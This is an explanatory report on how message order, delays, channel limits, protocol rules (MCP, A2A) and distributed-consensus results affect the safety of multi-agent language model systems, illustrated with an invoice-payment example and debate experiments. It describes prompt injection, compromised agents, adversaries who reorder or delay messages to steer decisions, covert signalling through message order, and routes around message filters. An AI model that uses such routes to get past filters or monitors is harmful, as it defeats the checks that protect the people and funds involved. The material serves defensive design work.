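# How message order and communication channels affect safety in multi-agent language model systems

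## How language model agents exchange messages

A multi-agent language model system is a group of two or more agents that exchange messages to do a task. Each agent is a language model that repeatedly reads messages and the results of tools, such as a web search or database query, and then acts or replies. Developers use multiple agents so that each can specialise, or so that several can debate an answer before the system gives one. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) cite two systems that write software. MetaGPT passes work from one agent to the next, and ChatDev does the same but adds a debate within each phase.

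All of these systems depend on channels, the routes by which one agent's output reaches another, such as direct messages, shared memory, files and message boards. An agent uses only its training and the text it receives to make a decision, so a warning has no effect if it arrives after the decision or if a summary leaves it out. A person who can add, delay or rearrange the text gains some control over the decision without changing the agent.

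### One message, from writer to receiver

Suppose a company has three agents handle its suppliers' invoices. A coordinator hands out the work, a checker compares each invoice with the contract and the supplier's emails, and a payer can make bank transfers. After checking an invoice, the checker writes to the payer that the amount is right, but that the supplier's bank details changed on Monday and somebody should confirm them by phone before the payer transfers any money.

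The checker's model produces only text. The software around it, called a framework, packs that text into a record. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a minimal version with nine fields, including the sender, the receiver, the time, the earlier message it replies to, and a label such as "inform" or "request". The framework looks up the receiver and sends it the record. A message-level filter, which is a program or another model, may inspect the message on the way and block or change it, but often there is no such filter. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, classes messages from other agents as untrusted input, alongside web content, and states that most current frameworks do not guard the point where such input enters the agent.

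Last, the framework turns the record back into text and adds it to the payer's context window, the text that the model reads before it answers. The window holds a limited number of tokens (pieces of words). This step loses some information. In the sample code of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the function that prepares the text for the model prints the sender, the label, the content and any extra data, but leaves out the time and the link to the earlier message. Unless the checker wrote a date into its note, a payer built this way cannot tell whether the note is ten seconds old or has been in a queue since yesterday.

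### Why colleagues, instructions and data look alike

When the payer answers, its context window contains the developer's standing instructions, the coordinator's assignment, the output of the bank's software, the checker's note, and perhaps the invoice. *ARGUS* (2026) lists other possible inputs, such as tool descriptions, retrieved documents, stored memories and installed skills. These inputs differ in format and in how much an agent should trust them, but an agent can use any of them as evidence for a later decision.

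The model reads all this as "a single stream of text" (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). Software wraps each piece of the stream in role tags, special markers that the model learned in training. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that these tags differ between model families. The roles are also ranked. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) lists the five that OpenAI supports, from most to least trusted: system, developer, user, assistant and tool.

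None of the five roles means "another agent", so a framework has to put another agent's message under a role designed for something else. The system in *POIROT* (2026), which runs on the LangGraph framework, relabels every message for each recipient, so an agent sees its own past messages as the model's and its peers' messages as a human's. With labels like these, the checker's note would reach the payer under the same label as an order from the finance director. Similarly, the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an open standard for messages between agents from different makers, labels the side that makes a request "user" and the side that answers "agent", so an agent that delegates work writes as "user".

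Better tags might help less than hoped. Ye and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text wrapped in different role tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then wrapped an entire conversation about gardening in user tags. Style outweighed the tag, as passages written like the model's own reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. These tests used web pages and user text, with no second agent, so applying the results to messages between agents requires a small inference, since those messages enter the same stream.

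Messages can also lose their provenance, the record of who wrote them and which sources they drew on. For example, if the checker copies a sentence from the supplier's email, the payer receives it as the checker's own. A network can verify the sender and show that nobody altered the text in transit, but Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks*, note that this information may no longer be explicit once the text enters the receiver's context or memory. They add that a message from an authenticated sender can still contain a malicious instruction.

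### What can vary

The invoice system could run on many different arrangements of the same three agents.

| Property | What varies | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | Who can send to whom: a star around one coordinator, a chain in fixed sequence, a mesh of all to all | Can the checker write to the payer directly? |
| Speaking order | The order in which agents take turns to write, each seeing what came before | Does the payer propose a transfer before the checker comments? |
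| Delivery order | The order in which finished messages or results reach the receiver | Does the bank warning come above or below the approval of the amount? |
| Delay | The time between writing and reading | Does the warning arrive before the transfer? |
| Bandwidth | How much the channel can carry per message, usually in tokens | Is there room for the warning? |
| Memory | Whether agents read a common store or keep private notes | Can the payer open the supplier's email? |
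| Filter position | At the sender, in transit, at the receiver, or in front of a common store | Does the filter have the email, or only the note? |

He et al. formally define each agent by the set of agents it can receive messages from and the set it can send them to. In the chain A₁ → A₂ → A₃, the middle agent receives from {A₁} and sends to {A₃}. At each exchange, an agent takes in the set of messages from its senders and then responds. This definition captures the topology but not the order of the messages, because sets are unordered. Since a context window is ordered, software must decide which message comes first, and the definition doesn't specify how.

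Speaking order is the order in which agents write their messages, and delivery order is the order in which a receiver reads them. In a debate, changing the speaking order changes what the agents write, because the second speaker has read the first speaker's message. Changing only the delivery order leaves the messages the same. To test whether position alone sways a decision, an experimenter has to keep the texts fixed and shuffle them. Order sensitivity is the degree to which a decision changes when the same messages arrive in a different order. An attacker can use it as one way to steer a decision, which means moving it toward an option the attacker chose in advance.

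Systems also differ in whether they deliver messages synchronously or asynchronously. In synchronous rounds, the software holds every message until all agents have finished writing, then delivers them together. No agent acts on a partial round, but each round takes as long as its slowest agent, and the software still has to put the messages in some order. With asynchronous delivery, the software sends each message when it is ready. The payer may then read "the amount is right" from one agent and make the transfer while another is still checking the bank details. This can happen even on a perfectly reliable network because, as Hu and colleagues observe, an update can arrive intact after the receiver has already reasoned from an outdated state.

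Bandwidth matters most at a handoff, when one agent passes work to the next in a summary, plan or note. The receiving agent usually cannot see the longer text behind it. Shared memory can partly make up for this, but agents that share a store may not all see the same contents. For example, the *POIROT* system keeps all messages in one shared state but shows each agent only the exchanges it took part in.

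### Who can interfere

Most attacks on these systems are forms of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in what an agent reads and the agent wrongly obeys it as an instruction. Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, which depends on how they define that goal. He and colleagues, for instance, count an attack as successful if the system's final output contains a behaviour they chose beforehand, such as an extra function in a program, or if the system refuses to answer. To evaluate a defence, researchers also need to measure benign performance, which is how well the system does its ordinary work when nobody attacks, because a filter that blocked every message would reduce the attack success rate to zero but also lower benign performance.

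The literature describes four kinds of adversary, which differ in the parts of the system they can access. A malicious user tries to override the developer's instructions through the system's normal input, a pattern that *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) describes for single agents. This attack doesn't require access to the system's internal channels.

An attacker who poisons outside content has even less access. *GreyZone* (2026) describes an attacker who controls part of what the agent reads, such as a document or a tool's response, and places instructions there. Whether this works depends on how the agent interprets the content and on the controls around the agent. For example, a payment agent that lacks permission to send money to a new account cannot do so, even if an email completely misleads it.

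A compromised agent is a member of the group that works for the attacker. It can send any message under its own name, so its messages pass every check on the sender's identity. In practice, this adversary overlaps with the previous one, because an honest checker deceived by a poisoned email is a compromised agent from the payer's point of view.

The fourth adversary controls the communication channel but doesn't alter any agent. In the version that He and colleagues tested, the attacker intercepts and manipulates messages to one victim agent without knowing the topology or which models the agents use. A hypothetical weaker adversary would only hold back or reorder messages. Because the text wouldn't change, a signature over it would stay valid.

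Agents can also lose safety information without an attacker, when their context windows fill up. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that when software cuts the oldest text, an agent can lose the safety instructions at the beginning, or a fact such as a patient's allergy. Summarizing the conversation, the usual remedy, can drop a subtle constraint. They base this on how the systems work and do not measure how often it happens. In the invoice example, the result could be the same as a successful attack, because the payer never reads the warning and sends the money to the wrong account.

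### What the protocols specify

Two open standards cover much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to its tools and data. A2A, which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to one another. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical deployment in which a coordinating agent queries internal databases through MCP and delegates subtasks to other organisations' agents through A2A.

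In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the client, on the agent's side, starts every interaction by sending a request to the server, on the tool's side, according to the protocol's *Overview* (2026). The server may send progress notices before it answers. Over the web, each request is a separate call with its own reply, so two calls that an agent makes together can finish in either order. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions and the redelivery of missed messages, according to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a reply stream breaks, the client loses the unfinished request and must send it again under a new number. A tool that had already made a payment might then make it again, unless its developer guarded against repeats.

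The Model Context Protocol (MCP) page *Streamable HTTP* warns that proxies, which relay messages between client and server, may delay messages by collecting them before passing them on. It recommends a header that tells proxies not to do this. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires a signature on the policies that MCP carries, and notes that the MCP specification does not include this rule.

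The A2A Protocol specification is stricter about order when an agent streams updates on a task. The agent must deliver updates in the order it generated them, and every client following the task must get the same sequence. A client can instead ask for push notifications, which the agent posts to a web address. The agent must try to deliver each notification at least once, but it may retry after a failure, may give up after several failures, and may deliver duplicates. The rules for push notifications don't guarantee order, so a retried update could arrive after a newer one.

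By default, an A2A request returns only when the task has ended or needs further input. A client that wants asynchronous work has to ask for an immediate return. The client can also limit how many past messages it gets back, in which case it receives only the most recent ones. According to the specification, messages are not "a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information". Results belong in a separate kind of object, the artifact, because a client that disconnects and reconnects may miss status messages. If the checker sent a warning about bank details as a status message, the client could miss it in the same way.

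An A2A message has an identifier and a sender role, but no field for a sequence number, a time or a signature. Developers can sign the agent card, the public file that describes an agent, but this is optional. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, advises developers to verify these signatures, but stresses that a valid signature protects the card's integrity and does not show whether the organisation behind the key should be trusted with the work. Authentication covers each hop separately, and Lotfi and colleagues found that the original requester's identity is not passed along a chain of delegation, so the third agent cannot check on whose behalf the second is making the request.

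The A2A order rule applies to updates within a single task. A coordinator that delegates to two outside agents has two tasks, so the order in which it reads their answers depends on which agent finishes first and how the developer's software arranges the replies in the context window.

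## What theory says about order, delay and limited messages

Two purchasing agents, A and B, work for the same company. A rule caps their joint spending at 1,000, and each sends the payer, P, a request for 600. Either purchase alone is within the cap, but together they total 1,200 and exceed it.

A filter that checks each message alone passes both requests, because each is for 600 and the cap is 1,000. Lowering the filter's limit to 500 would keep any two requests within the cap, but it would also block a single purchase of 600, which the rule allows. A filter that keeps a running total passes the first request and blocks the second. This keeps spending within the cap, but whether A or B gets the money depends on whose request arrives first. If two filters share the work and both read a total of 0 before either updates it, both requests pass.

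These filters contain no language model, only arithmetic and a threshold, and order still affects their results. A language model adds another source of order dependence.

### Why a model's answer depends on order

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers given one string of text. Swapping two messages that follow the payer's instructions changes that string, and nothing in the model forces the answers to match. With n messages there are n! possible orders, which is 6 for three messages and 120 for five. A developer who has tested an agent on one order of ten messages has tested one of the 3,628,800 orders that slow replies could produce.

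The dependence on order comes from two parts of the usual model design. Attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, ignores order by itself, as *Set-LLM* (2025) explains. Developers add positional encodings, which mark each token's position, and a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. Removing the encodings alone would not remove the dependence, because a model can reconstruct the order from the mask. Because of the mask, when A's request comes before B's, the model can draw on A's request while processing B's, but not the reverse. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) describes the same effect in models that rank recommendations, where an item's score depends on its position and on the items listed before it.

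Training may not fully remove a model's sensitivity to message order. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that an attention-only decoder model cannot learn to restore a shuffled sequence to a standard order, even when the input describes the shuffle. This is because the causal mask keeps later tokens from informing earlier ones. Deployed models have other layers and can write out intermediate text, so the proof doesn't show that they have the same limit.

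Changing the architecture can stop input order from affecting a model's output. *Set-LLM* replaces the positional encodings and attention mask with versions that treat the inputs as a set, and proves that the output is then the same in every order. *One Pass, Any Order* prevents the model from using other candidates when it scores each one, so each score depends only on the shared context and the candidate itself. A developer who rents a model from a provider can't make either change. Ignoring order isn't always desirable either, since a message that cancels "my last request" makes sense only if the model can tell which request came last.

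A simpler fix is for the framework to sort messages, for example by the sender's name, before passing them to the model. Arrival order then no longer matters. But agent A's message always comes before agent B's, so A always gets any advantage that position gives. Experiments are needed to determine whether there is one.

Other operations, such as adding numbers or counting votes, give the same result in any order. However, the order in which agents speak can still affect the count if they don't vote independently. If B reads A's vote before writing its own, B may vote differently than it would have if it had gone first.

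### Which request came first

A running total requires an order, and in a system of separate agents there may be no fact about which of two requests came first. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defines the order that does exist. Event a happened before event b if both belong to the same process and a came earlier, if a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from a to b. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, so neither can have influenced the other. If agents A and B send their requests without having heard from each other, the requests are concurrent.

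Serving requests in order of arrival can violate even this limited order. Suppose A requests 600 and then tells B, and B requests 600 as a fallback in case A's purchase fails. B's request came after A's, but it may travel faster and reach the filter first, in which case the fallback gets the money.

Lamport's remedy is a counter in each process. A process raises its counter between events and stamps each message with the current number, and the receiver moves its own counter past the stamp. If event a happened before event b, a has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that a happened before b, because the two may be concurrent. To put all events in a single order, the system orders them by number and breaks ties with a fixed ranking of the processes, which the designer can choose arbitrarily. A2A messages have no field for such a stamp, so they would have to carry it in additional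 data.

The counters also don't track influence that travels outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters a request on another. The friend's request can get the lower number even though it came later. Agents have many outside routes like this, such as a web page that both read or a user who talks to both.

Two designs apply these ideas to agents. In *Token Coherence* (2026), an authority raises a shared document's version number each time an agent commits a change. The design also supports vector clocks, which keep one counter per agent, for cases where a change to one document depends on another. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) attaches a vector clock to every message, so that a monitor evaluates its rules on events that could have influenced the current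 one. A monitor at the payer could then check whether an approval had reached the payer before the transfer, which a log sorted by time can't establish.

### Totals that go out of date

Order stamps alone don't help the two filters that both read a total of 0. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, models an agent's operation as three steps: reading shared values, generating text and writing the result. Generation takes seconds to minutes, and the values can change in the meantime. In Khan's constructed example, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a booking. Another agent then moves the trip to 21 June, but the first agent still books the old date, even though no part of the software has malfunctioned.

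A consistent snapshot isn't enough to prevent this. Both filters could read the same correct total of 0 and record their approvals on separate lines of a ledger. Neither would overwrite the other, but the ledger would still add up to 1,200. Database researchers call this pattern write skew. To prevent it, the system has to either check that the total is still current when it writes, or lock the total so that the other filter waits. In Khan's tests, the check added about 8% more tokens on one workload, while locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a payment filter, the extra tokens seem worth using.

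Teams of agents do run into these conflicts. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents twenty programming subtasks. When the agents chose their own tasks, some edited the same file at the same time and silently overwrote each other's work, and some started a task before another agent had finished the work it depended on. The median run had 19 failed tests, compared with 4 when the researchers assigned the tasks in advance.

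### Agreement when a member lies

If a separate ledger agent keeps the total and reports it to two filters, an attacker who compromises that agent can make it report 0 to one filter and 600 to the other. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this kind of fault through a story about generals who coordinate by messenger while some of them are traitors. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they follow the commander's order. Computer scientists have since called a member that may behave arbitrarily "Byzantine".

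Without signatures, a group needs n ≥ 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones. For example, a group made up of a ledger and two filters cannot tolerate one faulty member. Suppose filter 1 receives 0 from the ledger, and filter 2 reports that it received 600. Filter 1 can't tell whether the ledger sent them different totals or filter 2 is lying, because it receives the same messages in both cases. It must follow the ledger if the ledger is honest, so it has to use 0 in both cases. By the same reasoning, filter 2 has to use 600. If the ledger is the faulty member, the two honest filters therefore act on different totals.

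With a third filter, each filter can compare three reports: the one it received directly and the two relayed by the other filters. It follows the majority and refuses if no two reports agree. A single member that sends false reports can then no longer make the honest filters reach different decisions. A group of four members can tolerate one faulty member, and a group of seven can tolerate two.

The proof that this procedure works assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. The basic version also assumes that every member can write to every other. With signatures that nobody can forge, agreement is possible with any number of traitors, because the filters can show each other two conflicting totals that the ledger signed. Lamport and colleagues add that members who sign a series of values should number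 them, because an attacker could otherwise replay an old total with a valid signature.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the agreed value is correct. If an honest ledger misreads an invoice, even the best agreement procedure only ensures that all filters use the same wrong total.

Language model agents may fail to agree even when none of them lies. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one number that an honest member had initially proposed. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. Over 600 runs without a faulty agent, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement, and the rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Merely mentioning in the prompt that there might be malicious agents lowered the rate for the larger model, Qwen3-14B, from 75.4% to 59.1%. When malicious agents were added, the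 groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a corrupted value. These malicious agents couldn't send different messages to different members, so their task was harder than a traitor's in the theorem. The study used small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and stronger ones may do better. But the bound of 3f + 1 assumes that members execute a proven procedure, and a prompt asking agents to agree doesn't give them one.

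Some researchers report success when far more than a third of the agents are faulty. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) weights each agent's contribution by confidence and reports good results with 85.7% of agents faulty. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) weights agents by their record on earlier questions. When three of five agents were adversarial, this weighting raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on school mathematics from 65% to 75.5%.

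These results are compatible with the theorem because they address a different problem. An agent can check a mathematical answer for itself, whereas a lieutenant can't tell from the word "attack" whether the commander said it. Ebrahimi and colleagues also assume a trustworthy coordinator and a reward after each question that reflects the answer's quality. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) argues that the 2025 method implicitly relies on faulty agents to report their confidence honestly, so its own method has the receiver compute confidence instead.

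### When honest agents make the same mistake

The 1982 theorem assumes that a limited number of members are faulty and that the rest, the loyal ones, carry out the procedure correctly. Agents built on the same model can be hard to classify this way. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) consider agents that sign correctly, answer on time and tell everyone the same thing, but approve an action that breaks the rules. Agents that share a model, a prompt or a source may all approve such an action at once. For example, suppose one of four filters is compromised and the spending rule is vaguely worded. If two of the three honest filters read the cap as applying to each request separately, they and the compromised filter approve the second request for 600, giving it three approvals out of four.

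He and Yu add two quantities to the number f of Byzantine members. One, e, limits how many other members wrongly approve the same bad action, and the other, u, limits how many fail to give usable support to a good one. Each limit holds only with a stated probability. If N members have one vote each and an action needs q approvals, the requirements work out as follows:

- q > f + e, so that a bad action cannot collect enough approvals
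- 2q > N + f, so that two conflicting actions cannot both pass
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a good action can still pass

With N = 4 and f = 1, the last two conditions hold only if q = 3 and u = 0. The first condition therefore fails once e reaches 2, as in the example. Raising q to 4 would let the compromised filter block every purchase by not voting. Adding filters helps only if e grows more slowly than N, which may not happen when the filters are copies of one model.

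The same problem limits ordinary majority votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the variance of the share of agents that are right. If each of N agents is right with probability p and the average correlation between them is ρ, this variance is p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. As N grows, it shrinks towards zero if the agents are independent (ρ = 0), but levels off at p(1 − p)ρ if ρ is positive. Fifteen agents with a correlation of 0.5 therefore have a higher variance than two independent agents.

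Measured correlations between models' errors are high. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This comparison slightly disadvantages voting, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers are marked. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated when models come from the same developer, share a base architecture or are individually more accurate.

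*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's earlier finding in software engineering that program versions written by separate teams still failed together, and proposes choosing voters by their measured correlations. Another option is to adjust the number of votes required. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to votes from 28 language models on four tasks, and used it to choose thresholds when false approvals and false refusals are not equally harmful.

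### When a reply may never come

The procedures of 1982 also require a receiver to notice that a message is missing. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, analysed a system without that ability. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but possibly late and out of order. The processes have no synchronised clocks and cannot tell a stopped process from a slow one. The paper proves that under these conditions no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the group reaches a decision if even one process may stop without warning.

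The proof begins with a state from which both decisions are still possible. Whichever message is due next, some sequence of deliveries includes that message and leaves both decisions possible. Repeating this step forever gives a run in which every message arrives but the group never decides.

Suppose three filters must either all pass or all refuse B's request, and one stops responding. If the other two wait for it, they may wait forever. If they refuse the request, the third filter may already have passed it, and the filters would disagree.

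Fischer and colleagues stressed that such problems can still have practical solutions under realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. Agents usually sample their answers at random, so they aren't deterministic in the theorem's sense. But procedures that decide with probability 1 use randomness at chosen points, with a proven effect that random variation in wording doesn't have.

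Most systems use a time-out instead. If a message is due to start at time T, needs at most μ to write and transmit, and the clocks differ by at most τ, the receiver can stop waiting at T + μ + τ. With agents, it is hard to find a value for μ. The blog post *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* points out that an agent often reads a message only after it finishes its current reasoning or tool call, and a faulty tool call may never finish. The post suggests letting agents check whether another agent's process is still running, but notes that a process can be running and stuck.

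The post also argues that smarter agents won't remove these limits. The theorem supports this, but only for the worst possible timing, which an ordinary network would rarely produce for long. An attacker who can hold back messages is a greater concern, because they can exploit the rule for time-outs. If the filters refuse when a reply is late, the attacker can block purchases. If they approve, the attacker can break the cap by delaying an objection. Refusing is clearly the better default for payments. Designs with a leader have a similar weakness. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) notes that several faulty leaders in a row can delay a decision considerably, because the group considers one leader's proposal per round.

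### How much a narrow channel can carry

A developer can also restrict what a message may contain. A field with k permitted values carries at most log₂ k bits, so a field with eight values carries at most three. An instruction in prose doesn't fit, since a forty-character sentence takes 320 bits at one byte per character. The sender can only pick one of eight meanings the developer fixed beforehand.

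A false value can still fit the message format. Suppose A reports its spending in a field that allows only 0, 100, 200, 300, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000. A has spent 600 but reports 200. The filter adds B's request for 600, gets 800 and approves the request, so the company spends 1,200 in total. Checking the format cannot catch this, because 200 is a permitted value. The filter would have to compare the report with another source, such as the bank's record.

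The three-bit limit also applies to each message separately. A sender could spread the forty-character sentence over 107 messages, but only if something on the receiving side turns the values back into text. Someone who can choose the order of eight different messages can also convey up to log₂ 8!, or about 15.3, bits through the order alone. Sorting the messages before delivery prevents this.

The same limit applies to honest agents. In the invoice example, the checker could use such a field to report that the supplier's bank details had changed only if the developer had reserved one of the eight values for that warning.

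### Where the filters have to stand

A filter has no effect on messages that take another route. Suppose we add a coordinator, C, that reads outside email and passes work to A and B, which then write to the payer, P. The graph has four links: C→A, C→B, A→P and B→P. Filters cover every route from C to P only if the filtered links form a cut, a set of links whose removal would leave no path from C to P.

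| Filters on | Unfiltered routes in the original graph | Unfiltered routes if B can also write to A |
|---|---|---|
| A→P | C→B→P | C→B→P |
| C→A and C→B | None | None |
| A→P and B→P | None | None |
| C→A and B→P | None | C→B→A→P |

As the last row shows, filters on C→A and B→P are no longer sufficient if B can write to A, which opens a route around both. Shared memory has the same effect, because a file that B writes and A reads is a link from B to A even if no message passes between them.

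The smallest cut here has two links, because its size equals the largest number of routes from C to P that share no link. In a mesh of n agents, n − 1 links lead into the payer, and a developer would have to filter all of them to cover messages from every sender. Cuts can also help an attacker. Lamport and colleagues observe that if every path between two loyal members runs through traitors, no procedure can guarantee that the two agree.

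Cuts with the same number of links can differ in what they protect against. Filters on C→A and C→B check what comes from the coordinator, but miss anything A picks up from a web page it reads itself. Filters on A→P and B→P catch that too, but each checks only one request for 600. If they keep separate totals, the company still spends 1,200, even though every route is filtered. They need a shared total that is up to date when they approve a payment. A single filter at the payer's input would check both requests and could keep the total itself, but if it stopped working, the payer would have to stop all payments or make them unchecked.

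## Experiments on speaking order

A filter at the payer's input can check everything the other agents write, but what they write depends partly on who writes first. If the payer opens a discussion by proposing to pay, the checker reads that proposal before writing its own note. The checker may then confirm the amount but leave out the warning about the bank details, so the filter has no warning to pass on.

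Most experiments on speaking order use multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. In a sequential debate, the agents write one after another. In a simultaneous debate, every agent first answers alone and then sees the others' answers.

### The first speaker's advantage

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran sequential debates and changed only the speaking order. Each team had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, and the stronger model spoke either first or last. The researchers used seven models to make ten pairings of a weaker and a stronger model, such as GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash. Each agent wrote once per round for four rounds, and a majority vote over the last round's answers decided the team's answer. The teams answered 798 multiple-choice questions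 from four benchmarks.

Only the first of the twelve messages in such a debate is independent. The second speaker has read one answer, the third has read two, and from the second round on, every agent has read the whole discussion so far. The researchers also put every question to each model on its own to find out what each side would have answered without contact.

They used these separate answers to measure influence. Let S be the strong model's answer alone, W the weak model's answer alone, and F the debate's final answer. The measure covers only questions where S and W differ and F equals one of them, about 45% of the total. The strong agent's influence is the share of these questions where F = S. The other questions are excluded because either both agents started with the same answer, so the result can't show which one prevailed, or the debate ended on a third answer, so neither agent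 prevailed.

| Benchmark | Strong agent's influence when it spoke first | When it spoke last | Team accuracy with the strong agent first | With the strong agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.21% | 63.15% | 75.00% | 73.90% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.75% | 53.63% | 60.71% | 58.59% |
| SuperGPQA | 81.06% | 45.23% | 53.95% | 49.30% |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.35% | 73.32% | 85.45% | 83.95% |
| Average | 79.84% | 58.83% | 68.78% | 66.43% |

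In all 40 combinations of pairing and benchmark, the strong agent had more influence when it spoke first. Accuracy was higher with the strong agent first in 30 combinations, equal in 2 and lower in 8. The strong models alone averaged 62.32%, which was lower than the average for either speaking order.

Influence is a more useful safety measure than accuracy because an attacker may want one particular answer, whatever happens to average accuracy. The change of order moved roughly nine or ten out of 100 questions from the strong agent's answer to the weak agents' answer, but accuracy fell by only 2.34 points. Some of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, while others did the opposite or replaced one wrong answer with another. The weak agents' answer prevailed in about 20% of the contested questions when they spoke after the strong agent, and in about 41% when they spoke before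 it.

One debate in the paper shows how a correct answer can go unmentioned. The question asked what determines the standard dimensions of a shaft key, a piece of metal that locks a wheel to a shaft. When working alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, two copies of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite spoke first and chose the thickness of the key. Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose thickness too and never mentioned the shaft's diameter, so the weaker agents never had to argue against the correct answer. All three agents kept thickness as their answer to the end.

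The order mattered less when the strong model was much better than the weak one. Each additional percentage point of difference between their separate accuracies reduced the effect of order on influence by about 0.39 points. A team of similarly accurate models might therefore be more sensitive to order than a mixed one, although the experiment didn't include a team of equally accurate models.

The design also doesn't show how much of the effect comes from speaking first. A strong agent that speaks last is usually outnumbered as well as late, because the two weak agents before it have just agreed with each other. Xu and colleagues didn't test the order weak, strong, weak, which would help to separate these two effects.

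One-on-one debates can test the effect of speaking order without the influence of a majority. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) told two agents to argue opposite sides of a controversial topic and convince each other. The agent that started won 68% to 69% of debates with Llama 3.1 405B, 66% with GPT-OSS 120B, and 58% to 62% with Mistral Small 24B, depending on which side it argued. These results suggest that speaking first is an advantage. But a debate ended when one side conceded, and the second speaker was the first to have an argument to concede to, so this rule might explain part of the result.

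### Making the strong agent less agreeable

Xu and colleagues also tried to help the strong agent while keeping it in last place. They added a personality prompt that described it as low in agreeableness. They instructed it to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. Its influence rose by 9.55 points, to 68.38%, and the team's accuracy rose by 1.64 points, to 68.08%. The prompt recovered less than half of the influence the strong agent had lost by speaking last, but about 70% of the lost accuracy.

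In the debate about the shaft key, the less agreeable agent kept its answer and explained why the thickness follows from the diameter. Both weak agents switched to the right answer in the second round.

Making the weak agents more agreeable as well raised the strong agent's influence further, to 71.43%, but accuracy fell to 67.23%, probably because the weak agents contributed fewer useful objections. Making only the weak agents less agreeable lowered accuracy by 2.42 points, and making the strong agent more agreeable lowered it by 5.13 points. A developer therefore has to know which agent is the most reliable before instructing it to hold its position. If an attacker controls that agent, the instruction helps the attacker.

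### Results that seem to disagree

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern, in which later viewpoints had more weight. In its simultaneous debates, ten agents answered a question alone, and each then received a list of the others' answers and wrote a new one. Putting the correct answers at the end of the list raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on logic puzzles from 41.2% to 64.0%. The gain for GPT-4o-mini was smaller, from 87.2% to 90.4%, and the larger qwen-plus stayed at 94.0%.

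In another test on a few selected questions, the researchers started with 40 correct viewpoints and added incorrect ones after them. Twenty incorrect viewpoints were enough to change the outcome by 50%, even though they were outnumbered two to one. Answers placed later had an advantage whether they were right or wrong.

Zhang and colleagues reordered finished texts, so their result concerns delivery order, which an attacker could exploit by reordering messages. Xu and colleagues changed what each agent had read before writing, so the texts themselves changed. Both effects can occur in the same debate. If two weak agents copy the first speaker's answer, that answer also fills the last two places in the list, where a preference for later text would help it further. Neither experiment measured this combination, but it explains how the first speaker could win even if each reader gives the most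 weight to what it read last.

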